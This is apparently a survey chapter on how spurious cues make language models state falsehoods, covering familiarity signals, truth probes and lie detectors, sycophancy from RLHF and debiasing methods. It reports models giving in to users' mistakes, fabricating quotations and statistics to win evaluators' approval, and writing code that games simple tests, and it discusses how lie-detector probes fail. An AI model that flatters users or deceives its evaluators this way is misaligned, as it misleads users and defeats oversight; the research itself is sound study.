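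Strengthening the known-answer signals in the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced answers such as "Hypothetical".

The same signals seem to explain a false answer that the researchers had not induced. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who is less well known, it declined to name one. Several of the known-answer signals from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy, but none were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these signals strongly enough, Haiku also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

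This is good evidence that the familiar name helped cause a false statement about a real person. But it explains only why the model answered, not why it chose that title. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model guessed a famous deep learning paper because it associates Karpathy with deep learning. That would be a shortcut like guessing a birthplace from a surname. To test this, researchers would need to suppress the signals for deep learning and check whether the title changed.

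The evidence also comes from only one case. The researchers had to push the signals far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, which they take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the "unknown name" signals was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are the successes.

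Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They tested the models on thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few recurring directions, to find directions that were active for only one group. One direction was active for unfamiliar names of all four types, including altered ones such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

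To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made the model decline almost 100% of the time, and removing that direction from its weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name direction, the closest match to the Karpathy case, lowered the refusal rate only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

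The researchers had found both directions in the version of Gemma without chat training. Since the directions also worked in the chat version, fine-tuning probably linked declining to answer to an existing familiarity signal. The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the question, and they attend less to unfamiliar names. Strengthening the unknown-name direction reduced these heads' attention even to famous names.

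One example looks like the surname error in an ordinary model. Asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma answered "Berlin, Germany". Barnhorst was one of the unknown players, and the model may have guessed from his German-sounding surname, although nobody tested this by changing the name. Moderate steering made the model decline to answer. But steering can also replace one false statement with another. At a strength of 500, which is within the range the researchers used in their main test, the model called Barnhorst a professional soccer player.

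### Is familiarity a spurious feature?

A surname predicts where someone was born, while familiarity with a name predicts whether the model has learned the fact that the user wants, and so whether it should answer. Familiarity and knowledge are correlated because a model that has often seen a name in its training data has usually also learned more about the person. The name's frequency is the outside variable that affects both, as family origin affects both surname and birthplace.

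Under the causal definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on what one changes. If the user asks about an obscure researcher instead of Karpathy, the model is much less likely to know the answer, so the familiarity of the name in the question is not spurious. But strengthening the internal signal alone, as in the Batkin experiment, doesn't change what the model knows, so the signal is spurious as a sign of knowledge.

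Necessity and sufficiency, the two quantities that Joshi and colleagues use for words such as "not", give a more practical answer. Familiarity is high in necessity because a model rarely knows facts about someone whose name it has hardly seen. It is lower in sufficiency because a model can know Karpathy's field without knowing his publications. A model should therefore use familiarity together with the rest of the question rather than ignore it.

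Suppose users ask a model 1,000 questions about people familiar to it, and it has learned 900 of the answers. If familiarity alone switches off its default of declining to answer, the model answers all 1,000 questions, and up to 100 of its answers are false. By the same rule, it would decline a question about an obscure person even if it had learned the answer. Neither study measures how many of a model's false answers arise this way.

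### Probes that fail on negated statements

Researchers could tell whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use what it has learned if they could read from its activations whether it represents a statement as true. Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that a small neural network could do this. They trained it on the activations for simple true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, and it also worked on subjects it had not been trained on.

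In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA-30B and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these statements were true, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate. The table shows the range of the probes' accuracy across three layers of the model.

| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
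|---|---|---|
| Original statements, new subject | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, probe trained without negations | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, probe also trained on the originals and on negations from the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The probes misclassified more than half of the negated facts, so they must have relied on something that negation doesn't change. They may have been detecting how well the main words go together, which would lead them to classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training statements. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares this to the inference models that learned word overlap instead of entailment. In both cases, the training data contained too few examples where the cue and the intended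 signal differed.

The low scores in the last row are weaker evidence because the extra training data included only 550 negated statements, compared with about 16,000 of the original kind. A probe could get nearly all of its training examples right while ignoring negation, just as BERT could get nearly all of its MultiNLI training examples right while ignoring the rare exceptions.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation that leaves room for a real truth signal. As *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) summarises it, a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes two directions, a general one for truth and one that depends on whether the statement is negated. In a simplified version, let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The probe's score is then

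score = *a* × *t* + *b* × *t* × *p*

The probe's score is (*a* + *b*) × *t* for affirmative statements and (*a* − *b*) × *t* for negated ones. If the training data contains only affirmative statements, we can't tell from it how much of the probe's success comes from each direction. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.6, for example, the probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one wrongly. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two directions, so the probe can learn to use only the general one.

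This fits the earlier claim in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a straight line in their activations. It means that the probe failed under negation because of its training data, so the failure doesn't show that the model lacked a representation of truth.

### Methods that find the most prominent feature

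Labels are another weakness of probes, because people can only label statements whose truth they know. Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, tries to do without them. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to one. The loss for each question is

[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

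The second term penalises a probe for giving both answers a probability of 0.5. The hope was that few things in a model besides its knowledge would behave so consistently.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could track whether the question contains the letter "z". "Are cats mammals?" has no "z", so the probe sets *p*(yes) to 0 and *p*(no) to 1. Both terms of the loss are then zero, even though the probe has wrongly classified cats as non-mammals. The proof shows only that such probes exist, not that training would find them.

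*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* shows that probes can learn an irrelevant feature of the prompt instead of the correct answer. The probes had to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes, which differed only in their random starting values, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. A plot of the activations still showed some separation by the reviewer's own verdict, so that information was present but less prominent.

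"Banana" had no correlation with the verdict, so it is not a spurious feature in the usual sense. A supervised probe relies on features that predict the labels, but an unsupervised method can pick out a feature unrelated to truth. The Alice prompt also described her as an expert whom everyone copies, which may have made her opinion especially prominent. With an instruction-tuned model, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get an equally clear result.

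### Rewording, new subjects and role-play

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether a model's internal representation of truth survives a change of wording. They trained new probes on altered statements and tested them on other statements altered the same way, so a failure could not come from training the probe on the wrong kind of text. On simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. This fell when the statements had typos, changed word order ("Much to learn, you still have") or were translated into French and Spanish. Negation did not hurt the performance of a small neural network probe, which supports the view that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the probe's training.

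Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and depends on resemblance to the training text. Part of the decline on altered text may have a simpler cause, since a typo in a city's name can remove the information needed to judge the statement. That explanation is less plausible for changes in word order and for translation. Asking the model directly whether a statement was true also worked less well on altered text, so the decline was not specific to trained probes. The size of the decline varied widely in a comparison of models, with Llama 3.1 70B losing the most and Gemma-3 4B very little.

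Probes generalize only partly to new subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were 69% to 88% accurate on most new subjects, as long as the statements kept the same simple form. Haller and colleagues cite several studies in which probes failed on different datasets and tasks, and others in which probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of what probes detect instead of truth. The researchers told three models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants, so the models had the relevant knowledge.

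Most earlier probes did well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But every false answer then followed a character's prompt and every true one followed the standard prompt, so a partial-input baseline that saw only the prompt would get everything right. The researchers therefore also placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt. In three further tests, they set truth against another property:

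- likelihood, where earlier examples in the prompt make a false answer more probable than the true one
- persona belief, where the true answer contradicts what the model's character believes
- compliance, where the true answer breaks an instruction, such as "(13)" for 7 + 6 when the prompt asks for square brackets and the false answer is "[11]"

The table shows the AUROC of six of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

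| The probe's training data | Original prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
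| Pairs of truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, all five earlier probes usually ranked the false answer above the true one. The probes in the first two rows are based on work by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger, who is also an author of the new paper. Training on negated statements had solved the earlier problem for these two probes, but they still confused truth with obeying an instruction. This doesn't show that the model no longer represented the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* makes the same point about other probes that score below chance.

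The new probe was trained on true and false statements, their negations, and questions where the prompt tells the model always to answer wrongly. In those questions, the false answer both follows the instruction and is more likely, so the probe can't use either property as a substitute for truth. Its perfect scores on the three extra tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 on characters it had not been trained on is better evidence, and it scored at least 0.900 on the two other models.

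There are probably more such cues. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three extra tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so it must have been relying on a cue the tests didn't cover. The wording of its question seems to matter less. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) tried two other versions, asking whether the answer was honest or truthful, median accuracy fell only from 82% to 79%. Researchers at Anthropic found that simply asking a model to classify its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and that it was hard to do clearly better.

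Even a perfect probe of this kind would miss many surname errors. It can flag a false statement when the model represents something else as true, as the flat-earther's answers show. But if the model has never learned where a particular Petrov was born, it may represent "Petrov was born in Russia" as true, and nothing in its activations would contradict the answer. Signals that the model lacks knowledge are more relevant to such cases, but so far they are weaker. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction in a small Gemma model that responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation", and used it to predict which of the model's answers would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73.

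## Training on human approval and the false statements it rewards

Most of the cues discussed so far enter a model through the text it learns to predict. Chatbot developers usually add a later training stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

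The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In the most common version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that raters choose answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

*P*(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Training a reward model raises the score of the answer the rater chose and lowers the score of the other, but the data don't record why the rater chose it. Raters who can't check a claim have to judge the answer by other features, such as its length, confident tone or agreement with what the user already thinks. If these features often accompany good answers, or if raters simply like them, the reward model can learn to reward them instead of accuracy.

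### A long false answer and a short true one

Suppose raters rarely check facts, so when two answers are equally long and only one is true, they choose the true one 60% of the time. Suppose also that when two answers are equally accurate, they choose the longer one 75% of the time. By the formula above, being true adds ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 to an answer's score, and being longer adds ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10.

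A user asks where someone named Petrov was born. The true answer, "Toronto", scores 0.41, while a false paragraph about his childhood in Moscow scores 1.10, so the reward model predicts that raters would choose the false answer 67% of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of RLHF. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the language model starts with a probability of 80% for "Toronto" and 20% for the false paragraph, the raters' preference for length raises the paragraph's probability to 33% at β = 1, 67% at β = 3 and 89% at β = 5.

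However, a long true answer would score 1.50, beating both. A preference for length therefore produces falsehoods mainly when the model has little true material to add and invents details to fill the space. A preference for agreement with the user is more dangerous, because when the user is wrong, no answer can both agree with the user and be true.

Length is also a partly useful cue, since a longer answer often contains more of what the user needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which weakening the link between length and reward also made reward models worse at predicting people's choices. It also cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. The bias can also favor shorter answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that, on mathematical reasoning, ordinary reward models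 gave longer solutions markedly lower scores.

### Assistants that adopt the user's mistake

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear, even when it is false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested for it in five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They used four tests:

- They asked for comments on an argument, poem or solution, and said that they liked or disliked it.
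- They replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- They suggested an answer to a factual question, adding that they were really not sure.
- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem and named the wrong poet.

The assistants were sycophantic in all four tasks. In one case, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, but when the user doubted this, it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for LLaMA 2 and the smallest for GPT-4.

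The surname and co-occurrence studies mostly lacked this kind of evidence, in which a model answers correctly and then a cue makes it state a falsehood about the real world. The poem test also comes close to providing it. The researchers used only poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, such as John Donne's "Song", and the assistants often went along with the user who named the wrong poet. But the test counted a reply as going along if it mentioned the wrong poet and not the right one, so some of these replies may have accepted the user's premise without asserting it.

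A user's opinion is some evidence about the answer, unlike a date inserted into a film review, so a model that has only guessed might reasonably change its answer. But the assistants also deferred to users after stating high confidence in their first answer, and a user who is "really not sure" gives little reason to change it.

### What the raters had rewarded

To see whether human preferences encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset of raters' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices.

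The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so raters were not simply picking whichever answer agreed with the user. The analysis is correlational and depends on GPT-4's judgment of which answers were truthful.

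A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions. The user stated the misconception, and the reward model behind Claude 2 scored several replies. It gave a higher score to a persuasive reply that agreed with the user than to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

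The 95% figure overstates the effect of agreement, because the agreeing reply was well argued and the bare correction gave no details. The researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, using a related reward model to score them. Comparing the agreeing reply with the explained correction is fairer, although the explained correction had not gone through the same selection.

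Crowd workers without internet access also compared the agreeing replies with the explained corrections. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They presumably found the false arguments convincing.

Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues had a model generate several answers and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. This made the model less likely to adopt a suggested answer or repeat a wrong attribution. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave biased feedback and repeated wrong attributions more often. Some sycophancy was already present when that training began, so RLHF can't have been its only source.

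### More approval without more accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects the people who judge a model's answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it using either a reward model built for this task or a general one built from the public's votes on chatbot answers. In the other task, they rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

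Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
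| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent as long on the later answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer, so they had not become careless.

The models had learned to make wrong answers look right. Before RLHF, a model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more believable. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated quotations full of economic statistics, and the statistics convinced the evaluator. The models' programs also became harder to read after RLHF, and the wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators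 wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true measure of correctness. Accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. But it doesn't isolate one feature, because statistics, consistency and the number of quotations may all have raised the reward, and nobody varied them separately. Both models were small by current standards, and evaluators might have made fewer errors with more time.

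### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

The same kind of problem reached ChatGPT's users in an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's account that month, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the updated model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

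OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

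A made-up example shows how a small change in the weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores a correction one point above an agreeing answer, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer two points above the correction. The agreeing answer gets the higher combined score once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the total weight, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

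Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be especially prone to rewarding agreement with a user's mistake, because users are rating answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt, since they may share the mistake in it, but they did not test this.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, but the trial could hardly have caught the sycophancy because it measured approval too. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

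The episode provides limited evidence about untruthful outputs. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal and no count of false statements. The behaviour it listed included flattery, validating doubts and encouraging impulsive actions, which can do harm without any factual error.

### Measurements on newer models

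Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they compared the average score of 64 answers that agreed with the user with the average score of 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As the number of attempts grew, best-of-N sampling made a language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. Training on approval can therefore push a model towards the truth or away from it, depending on the question.

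Some of the 30% to 40% may come from missing knowledge, because a reward model that can't distinguish true answers from false ones has little basis for scoring the correction higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by testing reward models only on questions where they scored the right answer highest before the user suggested anything. Even with this restriction, it classes agreement with the user as an unsolved bias.

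Two other studies from 2026 looked for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. They compared saved versions of open models after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and after training on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three model families. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of their score after preference training.

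This is strong evidence against treating preference training as the main source of sycophancy in these models, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Human approval may still contribute, however. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training, so the smaller models may have learned sycophancy by imitating them. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data also scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the rejected ones.

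In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated two behaviours that other studies had combined. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, and measured both whether a user's suggested answer changed the model's answer and how far it shifted the model's probabilities. A model's lead is the log of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and that of the suggested one, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead.

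Suppose one model assigns a probability of 60% to its own answer and 20% to the suggested one, a log-probability lead of ln 3 = 1.10. Another assigns them 95% and 1%, a lead of ln 95 = 4.55. If the suggestion reduces each lead by 2, the first model switches and the second keeps its original answer, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Later training increased the models' leads by a factor of about two to twenty. Counting changed answers can therefore make a model look less sycophantic when it has only become more confident.

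When the claim appeared in the prompt with the question, it influenced even the base models, which had only been pretrained, and a professor's claim influenced them more than an unreliable stranger's. But when the user objected after the model had answered, the base models mostly kept their answers. The versions with later training changed theirs much more often, starting with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced this behaviour in the Tülu 3 family but increased it further in OLMo 2.

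These later versions gave in most often when the user named a different answer. They then switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same claim came before their answer. OLMo 2 switched on every question in the fifth where its lead was largest. A model weighing evidence should have resisted more on those questions, so OLMo 2 was evidently complying with the user. Qwen2.5 did resist more when its lead was large, which suggests the behaviour is avoidable.

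Yang and colleagues found that base models gave in much more, probably because the researchers' objections escalated from simple disagreement to arguments with citations. Yao and colleagues looked only at the letter of the chosen option. Neither study shows how often the largest commercial models of 2026 state falsehoods to please a user.

### A spurious feature or the wrong target

Sycophancy arguably doesn't involve a spurious feature. In the surname example, the training data contain people's true birthplaces, which the surname only predicts, whereas the data for a reward model contain raters' choices. If a rater chooses an answer because it agrees with the user, changing only the agreement would change the choice, so agreement is not spurious by Eisenstein's causal definition. On this view, the reward model has learned the raters' preferences, and the mistake was to use their approval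 as the target. Shapira and colleagues take this view when they call sycophancy "a feature of the preference distribution". The control experiment of Wen and colleagues also fits it, since replacing the target removed most of the problem.

Developers who collect human comparisons use approval as a stand-in for good answers, and a good answer to a factual question is a true one. Agreement with the user is spurious relative to that aim, because a user's opinion about rice production has no effect on which country grows the most. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* treats both length and sycophantic agreement as spurious attributes.

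The two positions are compatible because they concern different labels, approval and truth. Agreement can cause approval and still be a spurious sign of truth. In many cases the rater takes the shortcut, such as when someone with three minutes to judge a long argument uses statistics as a sign that it is correct. The reward model then accurately learns that habit.

This distinction affects which remedy will work. A developer can weaken the surname cue by adding true biographies of Petrovs born outside Russia. But adding more comparisons by the same raters would only teach the reward model their preference for agreement more precisely. To fix this, the developer would have to change what the raters can check or get the labels from another source. Even examples in which the user's opinion doesn't predict the right answer help only if their labels are correct.

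The usual test of a reward model is how well it predicts rater choices left out of its training data. If the raters favour agreement, a model with a perfect score also rewards agreement. Detecting this fault requires questions with answers established independently of the raters.

A reward model can inherit its raters' bias and also learn a shortcut of its own. It has learned a shortcut if it favours false agreement more often than its own raters do on the same pairs. An increase in sycophancy during RLHF doesn't show this, because optimisation amplifies even an accurately learned preference, as the Toronto example showed. Sharma and colleagues had both crowd workers and a reward model judge the misconceptions, and both became less reliable as the questions got harder. The human judgments used as the training target are therefore probably at least part of the problem. To measure how much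 a shortcut adds, the reward model's own raters would have to judge the same pairs.

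## Attempts to remove the cue or its effects

If a cue causes a model to state falsehoods, removing the cue, or the model's reliance on it, should reduce them. Most attempts have aimed to reduce wrong labels on benchmarks. A few have tried to reduce false claims about the world.

Removing a cue can make false answers more common. If a model has no information about a particular Petrov except his surname, training it to ignore surnames leaves it guessing among 200 places. Over 1,000 such people, its false answers would rise from about 100 to about 995, unless it also learned to answer "I don't know". Removing the cue should reduce falsehoods only where the model has better information than the cue, or where it declines to answer without the cue. Benchmark items usually meet the first condition because they contain the intended signal.

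### Four ways to weaken a cue

The simplest method is to delete the training items that contain the cue. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched the hypotheses in SNLI for phrases that occur mostly with one label. For example, 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. They deleted the items with such phrases and, for comparison, deleted the same number of items at random.

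The table shows the accuracy of ESIM, a neural network older than BERT. An item is "easy" if all its telltale phrases point to the right label, and "hard" if they all point to a wrong one.

| Training items kept | Whole test | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.6% | 97.6% | 68.2% |
| 67.4%, mild filter | 86.2% | 92.1% | 70.9% |
| 67.4%, random | 86.9% | 97.3% | 67.9% |
| 4.0%, strict filter | 65.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
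| 4.0%, random | 76.8% | 94.6% | 48.9% |

The mild filter, which targeted phrases that occur with one label more than 80% of the time, improved accuracy on hard items by 3.0 points over random deletion. The strict filter, with a threshold of 50%, narrowed the gap between easy and hard items from 29.4 points to 8.7, but accuracy on the hard items fell well below its original level. A narrower gap therefore does not by itself show that a model has improved.

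One can also break the correlation by adding new items instead of deleting existing ones. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of about 2,400 film reviews without making unnecessary changes. In one review, for instance, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8.

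Kaushik and colleagues had workers rewrite film reviews to reverse their verdicts. If 70 out of 100 reviews of horror films are negative, 70 of the rewritten versions are positive, so the combined set has 100 of each and the genre no longer predicts the verdict. A small neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on rewritten ones. When trained on both, it scored 81.7% and 92.0%. Kaushik and colleagues also had workers rewrite SNLI items, and a model trained only on the hypotheses from the combined set did little better than chance.

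Product-of-experts training keeps the data and changes what the model has to learn from them. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a deliberately limited model that sees only the cue, such as the overlap between two sentences. They then train the main model jointly with this bias-only model. For each label, they multiply the main model's probability *p* by the bias-only model's probability *b*, and rescale the products to add up to one:

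*p̂* = softmax(log *p* + log *b*), or equivalently *p̂* ∝ *p* × *b*

Training minimises the loss of the combined prediction *p̂* but changes only the main model. Suppose that, given the word "nobody", the bias-only model gives contradiction 90% and the other two labels 5% each. If contradiction is right, the combined prediction is already 90% correct when the main model gives all three labels equal probability. The loss is already low, so training does little to teach the main model the cue. If entailment is right, the combined prediction gives it only 49% even when the main model gives it 90% and the others 5% each, so the loss is still high. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the cue points to the wrong label, and it is used without the bias-only model at test time.

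This method raised BERT's accuracy on all of HANS from 62.4% to 67.9%, where chance is 50%. But simply giving less weight to training items that the bias-only model got right worked slightly better (69.2%), and the results varied a lot between runs.

The fourth method divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over *g* of (average loss in group *g*)

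Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, split MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the item contained a negation word such as "never". Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training items were entailments with a negation word. These items have 0.7% of the weight in an ordinary average loss, but they determine the paper's training objective whenever their group has the highest loss.

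Sagawa and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on its worst group from 66.0% to 77.7% by prioritizing the group with the highest loss during training, but they had to stop training early. When they let BERT train until it fitted nearly every training item, the loss was close to zero in all six groups, which left no group to prioritize. Accuracy on the worst test group was then 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training.

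### Lost accuracy and cues that nobody named

The mild filter and worst-group training each lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by 1.4 points, and product of experts lowered it by 1.3. Clark and colleagues describe such a loss as usual and unsurprising, because the cue helps on data from the same source as the training data. Counterfactual rewriting was the only method that did not lower accuracy, but its combined training set was also twice as large.

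A more serious limitation is that researchers have to know the cue in advance. Sagawa and colleagues needed to know which training items contained negation words. Clark and colleagues tested their method on Adversarial SQuAD, where each passage contains a misleading extra sentence that resembles the question. Their bias-only model looked for the sentence that shared the most words with the question, and product-of-experts training raised the score from 42.5 to 44.4. They then made the bias-only model ignore pronouns and numbers, because the misleading sentences never share those with the question. The score rose to 47.2, so more than half of the total gain depended on knowing how the test was built.

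They also planted two cues in MultiNLI. A token at the start of the hypothesis usually matched the label, and a token at the end marked whether the first one was reliable. The bias-only model saw only the first token, and the main model learned to overcompensate for that token. When the second token marked the first as random, the main model gave the suggested label an average probability of 22.5% instead of a third. Its accuracy when the first token was random was 71.9%, up from 63.2% without the method but below the 78.9% of a model trained without a useful cue.

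Counterfactual rewriting can similarly weaken part of the intended signal along with the cue, a problem that *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses mathematically. Ideally, the workers would change everything that determines the label and nothing else, but they may rely on a few simple edits. If they replace "great" with "terrible" but leave a sarcastic remark in place, the same remark appears once with each label, and the model learns from the pair that sarcasm doesn't matter.

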